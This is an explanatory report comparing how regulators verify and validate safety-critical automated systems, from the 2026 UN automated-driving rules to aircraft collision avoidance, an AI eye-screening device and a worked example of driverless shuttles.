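In June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations voted on two texts about automated driving systems. Their technical content closely matches, but there are two because countries approve cars differently. Under a 1958 agreement, an authority approves a type of vehicle before sale, and other member countries recognize the approval. Under a 1998 agreement, countries agree on technical rules and then decide separately how to put them into national law. The United States belongs only to the 1998 agreement and lets manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

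The text under the 1998 agreement, Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26, is final at UN level. The EU and 11 countries, including China, Japan and the United States, established it by consensus on 24 June, with three countries abstaining, according to the session report in *ADS* (2026), a page on the vehicle-rules tracking site GlobalAutoRegs.

A GTR does not change national law by itself. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each member is expected to start the process of adopting some or all of the text, and must notify the UN if it finds that it cannot. In *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, the law firm Sidley Austin argues that the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its own regulations. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance instead and is taking comments until July 2027.

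The text under the 1958 agreement, UN Regulation No. 185, is still a draft, according to a formal notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had reported in June that the forum had adopted the new rules and that they would enter into force in about a month. The regulation will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the agreement's parties object by 30 January 2027. If adopted, it will enter into force the same day, except in countries that have objected or said they do not intend to apply it.

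The text already appears as "UN Regulation No. 185" in working papers from October 2026, and a new UN workshop met that month to discuss how to apply it. Officials evidently expect it to pass, but the period for objections was still open in early November.

### What the UN rules ask manufacturers to show

In March, Japan's representative told the forum that the two texts depend more on management systems, safety cases and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests (GlobalAutoRegs, *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*, 2026). In the rules, "validation" covers all testing in simulation, on tracks and on roads. The table below sorts the main duties by the claim they support.

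| Manufacturer's duty | What the result can show | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Run a safety management system and have it audited | The company has suitable procedures and follows them | Verification of the company, not the car |
| Give users immediate feedback when they try to activate the system | This function works as required | Verification |
| Document what each simulator covers and where its limits are | Which simulated results deserve trust | Supports both |
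| Test driving in simulation, on tracks and on roads | How the car behaves in those scenarios, or how often it fails if they are representative | Either |
| Present a safety case | The residual risk is not unreasonable | Validation |
| Monitor and report on cars in service | The safety case still holds | Continues validation |

Of the authority's duties, auditing the management system has the least to do with the car itself. Under the draft guidance on a company's safety policy, summarized by GlobalAutoRegs, the authority verifies that the policy covers matters such as safety principles, organizational structure and how the company involves staff. A company could satisfy all of these requirements and still build an unsafe car, such as one that pulls away with a pedestrian underneath. The audit is useful because it gives the authority some reason to trust evidence it cannot check for itself.

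Regulators have to rely mainly on the safety case because many of the requirements on driving are qualitative. Sidley quotes the draft GTR's rule that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision". An engineer cannot turn this into a test without first deciding which collisions a car causes. Because of the same difficulty, Zhao and colleagues replaced "cause" with "be in" for their formal proof. In the EU's existing approval law for automated driving, the European Commission similarly explains that such systems are so complex that the manufacturer needs to supplement performance requirements and tests by demonstrating that the risks are not unreasonable.

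The general standard is that the system must be at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver". This resembles an acceptance criterion but has no number. Under proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers should explain how they apply the standard. They might model a reference driver or describe how a careful driver behaves, and no approach is presumed better than the others.

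Because of that flexibility, two manufacturers could each show that they meet the UN standard while accepting very different levels of risk. The two estimates of San Francisco's human injury-crash rate differed by a factor of five, even though both described average drivers. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a US industry group, told NHTSA that it was concerned about the standard and that requirements must be stated in terms that someone can assess and verify. A fixed number would make assessment easier, but regulators would have to choose one that suits both a motorway traffic-jam system and a city robotaxi.

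Even the requirements that can be verified don't always have a matching check. In a paper from September 2026, the UK found requirements in Regulation 185 with no specific provision for assessing them, and assessment provisions with no corresponding requirement. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists this paper among the topics for the next phase of work, which is due to produce draft amendments by January 2029.

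Delegates have also debated what the requirements should cover. In May, they considered a proposal from the group Sentient Futures to count animals as road users. The draft already listed animal behaviours that a system might encounter. Some experts asked whether the new definition would require cars to respond to insects. Testing a car would not settle that, because the question is about what the car should do.

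### What an authority's own tests can show

An authority can run its own confirmatory tests, but it can repeat only a small share of a manufacturer's work. It might not use a test track at all. A late amendment to the GTR, summarized by GlobalAutoRegs, clarifies that the detailed provisions on track tests apply only when somebody conducts or requires one.

Suppose an authority runs 20 tests and the car passes them all. If the 20 scenarios were a random sample from the ODD, the result would show with 95% confidence only that the car fails in fewer than about 14% of scenarios. That bound is far too weak to support a claim about injuries.

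The same 20 tests give better evidence about the manufacturer's reports. Suppose the authority picks them at random from thousands of tests that the manufacturer says the car passed. If 10% of those reports are wrong, the authority has an 88% chance of finding at least one error. If 1% are wrong, the chance is 18%. Confirmatory tests can expose widespread errors in a manufacturer's evidence, but they will usually miss occasional ones.

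SAE, the engineering body behind the 0-to-5 scale of driving automation, proposed guidance on the purpose of confirmatory tests. Under the proposal, which is on GlobalAutoRegs, these tests would verify that the manufacturer's testing was accurate, except for road tests that nobody can repeat exactly.

The European Commission proposed that assessors choose scenarios based on the driving feature, its ODD and the scenarios in the safety case, and GlobalAutoRegs notes that assessors could run them in simulation. Difficult scenarios are more likely to reveal a fault. But an assessor who takes every scenario from the safety case cannot discover one that the manufacturer left out. The assessor is more likely to find gaps by checking the safety case against the ODD description, for example if the ODD includes roads with trams but the safety case never mentions them.

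Under a proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), if a confirmatory test goes badly, the manufacturer gets the results and repeats the test. If it gets the same result, it has to develop a remedy. If not, the two sides discuss the difference and agree on what to do next. An assessor should be careful when the results differ, because the car may be unreliable even if the assessor made no mistake. A car that fails a scenario one time in ten will pass a single repeat 90% of the time.

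End-to-end systems make such disputes harder to resolve. Japan has asked the working group to consider whether these systems need their own requirements, because their failures can be hard to reproduce and trace to a cause.

The duty to monitor cars in service partly makes up for what an authority cannot test beforehand. Crashes are rare, so the European Commission has studied measures that might give earlier warning. In data with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at distinguishing crashes from normal driving. This means it would rank a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen normal drive about 88% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That is accurate enough to help engineers choose which drives to examine, but they cannot use it to calculate how many injuries a given number of close approaches would cause.

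The guidance that will explain all these provisions is also unfinished. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the forum will consider it in November 2026 and could adopt it in March 2027.

### Aircraft: checking the requirements first

Aircraft developers follow ARP4754B, a guideline SAE published in 2023. In aviation, "validation" means checking the requirements themselves. Engineers validate a requirement by tracing it to its source, analysing or simulating its effects, comparing it with similar aircraft, or having experts review it. They must also validate the assumptions behind it. The more serious the consequences of a failure, the more thorough these checks must be, and for the most critical functions someone other than the requirement's author must take part.

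Collision avoidance shows why the assumptions matter. Airliners carry a system called TCAS II, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Its designers assumed that a pilot starts to respond within 5 seconds of the first instruction and accelerates up or down at a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity.

Suppose a pilot in level flight gets a TCAS instruction to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, 25 seconds before another aircraft passes. A pilot who responds after 5 seconds will have climbed about 460 feet by then, and one who responds after 10 seconds will have climbed about 335 feet. The 125-foot difference is more than the 100-foot vertical separation that defines a near mid-air collision. Equipment tests can verify that TCAS gives the instruction at the right moment for a 5-second response, but only observations of pilots can show whether 5 seconds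 is realistic.

Designers also assumed that pilots would follow the advice. On 1 July 2002, two aircraft approached each other over Überlingen in southern Germany. TCAS told one crew to climb and the other to descend, but an air traffic controller had told the first crew to descend, and they obeyed him. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board. The advice would have worked if both crews had followed it. Later versions of TCAS are better at reversing their advice when one crew does the opposite of what it was told.

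Checking requirements early is especially important in aviation because regulators generally want failures that could destroy an airliner to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Butler and Finelli calculated that developers cannot demonstrate such a low rate by running the system.

### Three methods applied to ACAS X

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sponsored ACAS X, a successor to TCAS. Researchers assessed it in three ways during its development, so it offers a rare chance to compare what each method can establish about the same product.

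Engineers used a computer to generate the rules of ACAS X instead of writing them by hand. They described how aircraft tend to move, with probabilities for different manoeuvres, and assigned penalties to bad outcomes, with a very large penalty for a near collision and a small one for an unnecessary alert. The computer then worked out the advice with the lowest expected penalty in each situation and stored the results in a large table. Engineers can verify that the computer did this calculation correctly, but validation has to cover the probabilities and the penalties. If the penalty for alerts were too small, a correctly calculated table would still produce too many alerts, and pilots might start to ignore them.

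| Method | What researchers did | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Worked out when each piece of advice is certain to prevent a near collision, then compared this with the table | In some situations, the table's advice conflicted with the proven conditions |
| Stress testing | Searched simulated encounters for the most likely routes to a near collision | Near collisions that depended on badly timed manoeuvres |
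| Simulated encounters | Ran many encounters based on radar recordings, with and without the system | Lower collision risk than with TCAS, and fewer unnecessary alerts |

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) published the proof in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*. They used KeYmaera, the predecessor of the tool Strauss and Mitsch later used for following distances. For each piece of advice, they proved which combinations of altitude, speed and distance are safe if the pilot complies and the other aircraft keeps flying as it was. They compared these conditions with a development version of the table and found conflicts for the ACAS X team to examine. The proof covers a continuous range of situations, but it does not measure how often the conflicting situations occur, and it does not apply if the other aircraft changes course.

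*Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2015) used a search algorithm to control the chance events in a simulator, such as the pilots' manoeuvres. The algorithm treated ACAS X as a black box and learned to find the most probable sequences of events that led to a near collision. Corso and colleagues call this most-likely failure analysis, and it does not give a total risk.

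To estimate the total, researchers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which led much of the design work, simulated large numbers of encounters. They modelled these on radar recordings of real traffic and ran each encounter with and without the system. The usual measure is the risk ratio:

risk ratio = (near collisions with the system) / (near collisions without it)

Suppose a million simulated encounters produce 2,000 near collisions without the system and 200 with it. The risk ratio is 0.1, so the system cuts the risk by 90%. But it may also cause some near collisions. Perhaps 150 of the 200 would have happened anyway, while in the other 50 the aircraft would have passed safely without the system's advice.

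The ratio is easier to estimate than a crash rate because researchers don't need to know how often aircraft meet. If encounters become twice as common, near collisions with and without the system both double, and the ratio stays the same. But the ratio depends on the mix of encounters. Suppose it is 0.05 when the other aircraft flies steadily and 0.5 when it manoeuvres. If steady encounters account for 90% of near collisions without the system, the overall ratio is 0.095. If they account for 60%, it is 0.23.

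The three results are compatible because a system can give poor advice in some situations and fail in others that a search can find, yet still prevent most collisions. Engineers need the individual failures to improve the table, while a regulator deciding whether to replace TCAS needs the comparison of total risk. RTCA, a US standards body for aviation equipment, published the standard for the airliner version in 2018.

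### Machine learning in aviation

The standard airliner version of ACAS X uses its table directly. The ACAS Xu networks in the verification competition came from research on compressing a similar table for drones, so engineers could compare each network with the table it was meant to reproduce. A network trained to recognize runways has no such reference and is harder to fit into aviation's usual process. Developers of aircraft software normally trace every piece of code to a requirement, but nobody can do this for an individual weight in a neural network.

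The EU's aviation regulator, EASA, has proposed "learning assurance" to fill this gap. In its 2024 concept paper, EASA asks developers to specify the conditions in which the network will operate, show that their data represent those conditions, and then verify the trained network. Checking the data partly serves the purpose of requirement validation in ordinary software, because the data act as part of the specification.

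The 2024 concept paper covers systems that assist people or work with them, but not systems that act without supervision. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on more formal guidance for trustworthy AI. The FAA's 2024 roadmap favours a gradual approach and treats systems that stop learning before use separately from those that keep learning during use. Standards bodies in the United States and Europe have worked together since 2019 on a process for developing aviation products that use machine learning. These documents show the direction regulators are taking, but concept papers and roadmaps are not approval standards.

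### Medical devices: design verification and design validation

ISO 13485, the international quality standard for medical devices, has separate clauses for design verification and design validation. In verification, developers check the design against the requirements they started with, and in validation they check that the product meets the needs of its intended use. They must plan both, setting acceptance criteria and, where appropriate, justifying the sample size. They must validate a product that represents what they will sell, such as one of the first production units, and finish validation before releasing the product to customers.

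The US quality rule for medical devices has incorporated ISO 13485 since 2 February 2026. The older US rule made the same distinction between verification and validation in different wording, and defined validation in terms of users' needs and intended uses.

An insulin pump might be required to deliver each dose to within 5%. Engineers can verify this in a laboratory by weighing the fluid. They also need to know whether patients can read the screen at night and respond to the alarms, and whether their blood sugar stays in a safer range. A pump could deliver every dose accurately and still harm people if its software set the doses too high.

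### An autonomous eye test

In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized IDx-DR, the first medical device to use AI to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the image. It checks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software either refers the patient to a specialist or recommends another test in a year.

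Abràmoff and colleagues tested an earlier version of their AI system for detecting diabetic retinopathy on stored images in 2016, then ran a clinical trial that they published in 2018 as *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*.

| | Stored images | Clinical trial |
|---|---|---|
| People | 874, from a public French collection | 900 enrolled at 10 primary care sites, 819 in the main analysis |
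| Reference standard | Specialists' grading of the images | A reading centre's grading of wider photographs and scans of the retina |
| Share of disease cases detected (95% range) | 96.8% (93.3–98.8%) | 87.2% (81.8–91.2%) |
| Share of people without it correctly cleared (95% range) | 87.0% (84.2–89.4%) | 90.7% (88.3–92.7%) |

The test on stored images is bench evidence of how well the software recognizes disease in pictures already taken. The trial also tested whether clinic staff with brief training could take usable photographs, and they did so for 96.1% of patients.

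The share of cases detected fell by nearly ten percentage points, too much to attribute to chance. The comparison doesn't isolate the cause, because the trial used a newer version of the software, different patients and a more demanding reference standard, which could find disease that is hard to see in an ordinary photograph. A regulator who had only the first column would have expected the software to miss about 3% of cases in clinics, but it missed about 13%.

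Before the trial, the researchers set targets of 85% for cases detected and 82.5% for people correctly cleared. The results exceeded both, but the range for the detection rate extends below 85%, so the true rate could be slightly under the target.

How useful the device will be depends on how common the disease is, as well as on these two rates. When about 24% of people have the disease, as in the trial, about three in four of the patients the software refers have it. In a clinic where only 10% have it, about half of the referred patients would. The exposure model matters here as it does for cars, though a clinic can estimate it much more easily.

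The trial measured diagnoses and did not test whether the device prevented blindness. A correct result helps only if the patient sees a specialist afterwards. Wolf and colleagues (2024) studied part of this step in a randomized trial of 164 young people with diabetes. Everyone offered the AI test completed an eye examination within six months, compared with 22% of those referred to an eye specialist in the usual way. This is evidence of how the device works within the care system, which no test on stored images could provide.

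### Why the sectors differ

The UN rules, ARP4754B and ISO 13485 all require evidence about how a company works as well as what it makes. An authority cannot examine every line of code or every test, so it checks whether the people who did that work are competent and organized. Regulators in all three sectors also require companies to report problems after release. The sectors differ in how much regulators can learn before release from testing the finished product.

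Trials are practical for an eye test because the disease is common and regulators accept a fairly high error rate. With 198 cases, Abràmoff and colleagues could estimate the detection rate to within about five percentage points. Showing that the test detects 9,999 out of 10,000 cases, the earlier requirement for pedestrians, would have taken about 30,000 cases without a miss. A miss rate of 13% is tolerable partly because many patients would otherwise have no examination at all. The disease also usually develops slowly and patients should return within a year, so a later examination can find a missed case, whereas a car that fails to detect a pedestrian has no second chance.

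Patients can also consent to a trial in which researchers randomly assign them to the device or to ordinary care. Car developers could randomly assign passengers to automated or human drivers, but they could not ask every pedestrian on the route for consent, and they would still need to log millions of miles to compare serious injuries.

Aviation cannot rely on such trials either, because mid-air collisions are far too rare. But its environment is much more constrained than a road. Air traffic control keeps aircraft apart, most of the aircraft an airliner meets broadcast their altitude, and a few numbers describe an encounter between two of them. Engineers can therefore calculate a table of collision-avoidance advice, prove properties of it, and simulate encounters from radar data. A car has to recognize a cyclist before it can calculate anything about the encounter, and Liu and colleagues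 had to leave recognition out of their crash-rate estimate.

An eye test takes place in an even narrower range of conditions. The patient sits still in front of a specified camera, and the software can reject a poor photograph. A car travelling at 50 km/h can't wait for a better image, so it has to keep driving or stop safely with incomplete information.

Access to a product's internals also varies. The ACAS X standard specifies the logic itself, so equipment makers can check their products against the same reference and outside researchers can study it. The logic of an automated car belongs to its manufacturer. An approval authority can demand documents and audits under the UN rules, but with an end-to-end system even the manufacturer may be unable to explain a decision. A clinical trial avoids this problem because it needs only the device's outputs and an independent record of who had the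 disease. Car regulators have no equally quick black-box test for rare injuries, so they rely heavily on a safety case written by the manufacturer and on reports from cars in service.

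## How should the methods be chosen for a particular assessment?

A manufacturer that writes its own safety case usually also chooses the tests behind it, but ISO 21448 limits that choice. According to Betschinske and colleagues, the standard requires developers to justify why their methods and validation targets are suitable for showing that the system meets the acceptance criteria. The methods must also cover enough of the relevant scenarios, both known and unknown. For example, a developer with a good simulator must still explain why simulation can support the claim in question.

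### From claim to method

An assessor can reach a justified choice by starting with the claim and working towards the method:

1. Write the claim as a sentence that evidence could show to be false, including the conditions it covers and any numbers.
2. Decide whether to judge it against a stated requirement (verification) or against safety in use (validation).
3. Note the circumstances: whether the claim concerns a component or the whole system, how rare the harm is, how much of the internals the assessor can see, how far development has got, and how independent the assessor is.
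4. Choose a method that would probably expose the claim as false if it were false.
5. Write down what the method leaves open and how someone will deal with it.

Limited access to the system and its stage of development often rule out some methods before anyone compares their quality. Proving properties of software or measuring a single sensor requires access to the system's internals, but testing the complete vehicle does not. Before a prototype exists, engineers can review requirements, analyse models and run simulations, but they cannot measure a stopping distance. They can use injury counts only after release, and only if injuries happen often enough.

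The assessor's independence affects how far others can rely on the result. A developer's proof is as valid as anyone else's, but the developer also chose which property to prove, and an outside assessor can question that choice.

| Claim | Purpose | Suitable method | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A component always obeys a precise rule | Verification | Proof or model checking, with fault injection | Whether the model's assumptions hold on the real vehicle |
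| A physical function stays within a limit | Verification | Requirement tests on a track | Conditions outside the tested range |
| A component succeeds at a required rate | Verification | Statistical test on a representative sample | Groups that are rare in the sample, and whether the rate is high enough |
| The whole system handles a listed scenario | Verification | Scenario tests in simulation and on a track | How often the scenario occurs, and what the list omits |
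| Injuries stay below the acceptance criterion | Validation | Risk estimate from exposure data, scenario tests and component rates | Errors in the exposure model, joint failures and missing hazards |
| The requirements cover every serious hazard | Validation | Hazard analysis, exploratory driving and monitoring | Hazards that nobody has thought of or met |
| A fleet injures fewer people than human drivers do | Validation | Crash counts after release | Very rare harms, and the choice of human benchmark |

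### Five claims about a shuttle

Suppose a town plans to run five driverless shuttles on a flat, fixed route through its centre. Their top speed is 30 km/h, and together they will operate for 20,000 hours a year. The developer makes five claims about them. All the figures are invented.

**The shuttle cannot exceed 30 km/h.** This requirement applies to the speed limiter, a small part of the software. Test drives alone cannot show that it is always met, but the limiter is simple enough for a proof. The limiter cuts the motor's power when the measured speed reaches 29 km/h and takes up to 0.2 seconds to do so. The motor can accelerate the shuttle at no more than 1 m/s², which adds at most 0.72 km/h in that time. The shuttle can therefore reach at most 29.72 km/h. Engineers would also inject faults to find out what happens if the speed sensor fails.

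The proof assumes that the measured speed is right and that the shuttle cannot gain speed without its motor. If a mechanic fits tyres with a 2% larger diameter, the wheels turn more slowly at any given speed, and the shuttle can reach 30.3 km/h. The developer could address this by specifying the tyre size and checking the measured speed after each tyre change.

**The brakes stop the shuttle within 13 m from 30 km/h.** Engineers can test this requirement on a track with full and empty shuttles on wet and dry surfaces. At a deceleration of 3 m/s², the shuttle needs 11.6 m to stop. Thirty passes in a random sample of conditions would show, with 95% confidence, only that fewer than about 10% of stops exceed 13 m. The measured distances are more informative. If all 30 were between 11.4 and 11.8 m, a stop of more than 13 m would be very unlikely in similar conditions.

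These tests don't show whether 13 m is the right requirement. Harder braking would protect pedestrians better but might make standing passengers fall. The track tests don't have to be elaborate. ISO does not intend ISO 21448 for existing functions, such as airbags and stability control, that have well-established and trusted assessment methods. An assessor can reasonably treat ordinary brakes the same way and spend more time on the pedestrian detector.

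**The detector finds at least 9,999 out of 10,000 pedestrians by the time they are 20 m away.** The shuttle travels 4.2 m in the half second before it brakes and then needs 11.6 m to stop, so 20 m leaves about 4 m to spare. As before, about 30,000 independent detections without a miss would support this rate with 95% confidence. If each shuttle passes 100 pedestrians an hour, the fleet can record that many in 60 hours of supervised driving.

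Recordings from one week in June include no dark winter afternoons, and many of the pedestrians will be the same commuters every day. The developer should spread the recordings over the year and be cautious when counting repeated sightings of the same person. Even a good sample of pedestrians does not show whether people on the pavement are as easy to detect as people who step into the road.

**At that detection rate, injuries stay below the acceptance criterion.** This claim is about safety in use. Suppose the criterion allows one severe or fatal injury to a pedestrian in 2 million hours. To support the claim with 95% confidence, the fleet would have to run for 300 years without such an injury, so the developer has to calculate the risk from its parts instead.

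Suppose someone steps out in front of a shuttle once every five hours. The detector misses 1 in 10,000 of these people, one miss in ten leads to a collision, and one collision in ten causes a severe or fatal injury. The estimate is then:

0.2 × 0.0001 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 2 × 10⁻⁷ injuries per hour

That is one in 5 million hours, which meets the criterion. But suppose half of the people who step out do so from behind parked vans, and the detector misses 1 in 1,000 of them. The estimate rises to 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, more than twice the limit. The detector could still meet its requirement for pedestrians overall, because very few of the people the vehicle passes step out from behind a van.

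The developer therefore needs scenario tests that concentrate on people stepping out. A published list can help the developer choose other scenarios. Mcity (2020) compiled 50 scenarios for its competence test and recommends choosing a subset that suits the vehicle's operating domain. The shuttle, for example, would not need a test of merging onto a motorway. The developer must also repeat the risk calculation for other hazardous behaviour, such as braking when nothing is there, which could injure passengers.

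No method can establish that nobody has overlooked a serious hazard. The developer can support the weaker claim that the team has searched systematically and that new hazardous situations are now rare. Analysts can work through how each decision or command could lead to harm. The analysis should extend beyond the operational design domain (ODD), because the system may leave it during operation. For example, a shuttle that is not supposed to run in snow might be halfway round its route when snow starts to fall.

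Exploratory driving can then reveal what the analysts missed. Koopman, Hierons and Khastgir (2019), in *Certification of Highly Automated Vehicles for Use on UK Roads*, suggest looking for things such as vandalized road markings, people who deliberately interfere with the vehicle, and changes in traffic that the vehicle itself causes. If the shuttles drive for 2,000 hours without meeting a new hazardous situation, the developer can be 95% confident that such situations arise less often than about once every 670 hours. The fleet could still meet up to 30 such situations in its first year, so the town needs a way to report them and to stop the service if necessary.

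A fixed route makes this search easier. Zhao and colleagues warn that test miles quickly become less useful when a car keeps driving the same quiet highway. Repeating the route does reflect how a shuttle is used, but testing only at 11 am on weekdays would not show what happens when school ends.

### Which evidence survives a change?

Suppose the developer has evidence for all five claims, and then one circumstance changes. An outside assessor might review the shuttle without access to its internals, the developer might replace the pedestrian detector, or another town might buy the same vehicle.

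| Claim | Outside assessor | New detector | New town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit | Can test it but cannot check the proof | Evidence survives if the limiter is separate | Proof may not apply on hills |
| Braking distance | Can repeat the tests | Evidence survives | Needs new tests on hills |
| Detection rate | Can observe only the shuttle's reactions | Needs a new estimate | Needs a new sample |
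| Injury rate | Needs the developer's data | Exposure data survive, but the risk needs recalculating | Needs new exposure data |
| Overlooked hazards | Can make an independent search | Needs a review of what could change | Needs a new search of the route |

An outside assessor has less evidence for judging the shuttle, although the shuttle is as safe as before. Only the brake tests are as easy for the assessor to repeat. The assessor can check the limiter by measuring the shuttle's speed independently, but test drives cannot replace the proof. If the assessor sends a dummy into the shuttle's path 300 times and the shuttle stops every time, the result supports a success rate of about 99%, far below 99.99%.

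*Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues, 2023) argues that some assessments need access to a system's internals, but that the developer may not have to reveal sensitive algorithms. For instance, the shuttle could record each object it detects and the distance to it. With those records and an independent count of pedestrians, the assessor could estimate the detection rate without seeing the detector's code.

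An outsider is also better placed to look for overlooked hazards, because the developer's assumptions are less likely to limit the search. Koopman, Hierons and Khastgir propose that independent test houses keep some scenarios private. If a vehicle fails one, the developer learns only the general type of failure, such as a failed interaction with a cyclist. This gives the developer a reason to improve how the vehicle handles cyclists instead of tuning it to pass one test.

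Zhao and colleagues say it is an open question whether every software update, major or minor, requires regression testing, which repeats earlier tests to check that a change has not broken anything. An assessor can narrow the question by asking which claims depend on the part that changed.

If the limiter runs on its own computer and takes no input from the detector, its proof still holds when the detector is replaced. The brake tests also remain valid. The developer needs to measure the new detector's detection rate, but can use the old recordings to do so if the sensors are the same. It can also keep its data on how often people step out, unless the new detector makes the shuttle drive so differently that pedestrians change their behaviour. It should still run some tests of the complete shuttle, because the list of affected parts may be wrong.

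In a 2017 talk, Koopman proposed basing the safety argument on simple "safety envelopes", which define when a system may drive freely and when it must take a safe fallback action, much as BMW's checking channels do. The developer could then update the complicated driving software and keep much of the evidence for the envelope, unless the envelope depends on the new pedestrian detector.

In a new town, the shuttle's hardware and software are unchanged, but its route includes a 10% hill and a busy market street. Gravity reduces its deceleration on the way down from 3 to about 2 m/s². From 30 km/h, it now travels 4.2 m before it starts braking and about 17 m more before it stops. A detector that finds every pedestrian at exactly 20 m would meet its requirement, but the shuttle would stop too late. The proof for the limiter also fails on the hill because the shuttle can gain speed with its motor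 off.

In the market street, people step out five times as often, so the estimated injury rate rises to 10⁻⁶ per hour, twice the limit. The flat-road brake tests and the tests of the limiter's code are still useful, but they no longer support the same conclusion about safety. Koopman, Hierons and Khastgir likewise recommend certifying a vehicle for a specific ODD and requiring further certification for a new one.

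The developer can sometimes change the service instead of the vehicle. If the shuttle descends the hill at 20 km/h, it needs about 10 m to stop, including the distance it travels before braking. But this adds a requirement to hold that speed downhill, which the developer must verify.

### Giving each test phase its own purpose

A project that tests in simulation, then on a track and then on the road can easily repeat the same tests in increasingly expensive ways. *Toward a Framework for Highly Automated Vehicle Safety Validation* (Koopman and Wagner, 2018) proposes using more realistic tests to check the assumptions behind less realistic ones. Suppose the shuttle's simulator assumes a deceleration of 3 m/s² on wet cobblestones. Engineers could measure braking on wet cobblestones instead of repeating 50 simulated journeys on a track. If the deceleration is really 2 m/s², they know to doubt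 any of their thousands of simulated results that relied on the higher figure.

Engineers still need to repeat some complete runs, to catch errors in assumptions that nobody had listed.

Koopman and Wagner also separate five goals that developers often combine under "validation". For the shuttle, they could become these questions:

- Requirements: do they cover what the shuttle will encounter?
- Environmental model: does the simulated town resemble the real one closely enough?
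- Correctness: does the software choose the right action?
- Robustness: does it still do so when a sensor gives poor data?
- Test scenarios: do the tests include enough of the situations that matter?

One successful journey may contribute a little to all five answers without settling any. Engineers who choose a purpose beforehand know what to measure. For example, a test of robustness needs deliberately degraded sensor data, while a check on the scenarios needs records of situations missing from the test set.

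Koopman and Wagner also want developers to be able to tell whether a vehicle passes a test for the right reason. For example, the shuttle might stop in front of a dummy because it detected the metal rail the dummy moves on. A tester who saw only the shuttle stop would count this as a pass, but one who checked the detector's records would see that it would probably have missed a real pedestrian.

Koopman, Hierons and Khastgir assign each test setting a main purpose. Road driving is for discovering requirements, simulation is for verifying the system against them, and track tests are for finding errors in the simulator as well as in the vehicle. When road testers discover a new requirement, for example because a street performer's costume confuses the shuttle, they should add it to the specification, make the simulator more realistic, write new test cases, or do some combination of these. Driving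 another 1,000 hours would not fix the problem.

The framework helps developers decide what a test is for, but not how much testing is enough. Xingyu Zhao and colleagues list when to stop testing and how to estimate residual risk among the fundamental open questions in scenario-based testing. Developers still need an acceptance criterion and a statistical argument to decide when to stop. Koopman and Wagner's plan also includes monitoring after release, throughout the vehicle's life.

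### When several methods agree

Chance and colleagues recommend matching the amount of evidence to the risk. A single method may be enough for a low-risk property, but for a high-risk one they want several independent methods that give consistent results. The shuttle's developer might accept one method for checking that the passenger display works, but might test pedestrian detection with recordings from the route, dummies on a track and a simulator.

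Results from different methods corroborate each other only if they support the same claim. If the recordings cover daylight and the track tests cover darkness, passing both gives wider coverage, but neither result confirms the other. Chance and colleagues suggest treating such evidence as if it came from a single source. This is a sensible rule for judging confidence in one property, although the wider coverage is still valuable.

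Two methods may agree on a claim because they share a mistake. Suppose each method has a 10% chance of passing an unsafe detector. If their errors are independent, the chance that both pass it is 1%. Now suppose each method's total chance of error is still 10%, but there is a 5% chance that a shared flaw makes both pass the detector. If their other errors are independent, the chance that both pass it is about 5.3%. Adding the second method then roughly halves the risk of passing an unsafe detector, instead of reducing it tenfold.

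For the shuttle, a labelling rule that does not count wheelchair users as pedestrians could cause a shared flaw. If the developer uses that rule both to label the recordings and to create the simulated people, neither test will reveal that the detector misses wheelchair users. A track test might reveal it, but only if the testers think to include a wheelchair.

Calculations can share assumptions too. The National Research Council's *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1998) discusses RAPTOR, a model that estimates a system's reliability from its components. The panel's preliminary impression was that the model would be useful only if operational experience had already given good estimates for each component, and if it was reasonable to assume the components were independent. If engineers put the same component estimates and independence assumption into a second program, agreement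 between the two results would help check the arithmetic but would provide no new evidence about the components.

An assessor can judge how much weight to give agreement between methods by listing the assumptions behind each method and asking what would happen if one were false. Suppose the developer estimates the injury rate with both the short formula above and a detailed simulation, and both assume that one person steps out every five hours. If the true figure is one every hour, both estimates will be five times too low but will still agree. A separate count by roadside cameras would be a much better check than another simulation that uses the same figure.

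Disagreement between methods can be more informative than agreement. If the detector misses 1 in 10,000 pedestrians in the recordings but 3 out of 200 dummies on the track, the dummies may be unrealistic or the recordings may include too few difficult cases. The developer has to find out which before averaging the results or choosing the better one.

For some properties, there may be no second independent method. Chance and colleagues would then carry the risk into operation and reduce it there, but they warn against carrying over too much. The town could keep an attendant on board at first, but the attendant would need enough time and a suitable control to prevent a collision.

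### Is the boundary too blurred to guide the choice?

Some engineers may object that verification and validation overlap too much for step 2 to work. Koopman, Hierons and Khastgir acknowledge that no dividing lines between validation, verification and certification have been universally accepted. Zhao and colleagues write that road testing is "in a certain sense" the only way to validate an automated vehicle. By that standard, the shuttle's injury calculation would not count as validation, although its purpose is to judge safety in use.

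The detection rate is a harder case. If the developer derived the required rate of 9,999 out of 10,000 from the acceptance criterion, testing the system against that rate verifies a requirement and also provides part of the validation.

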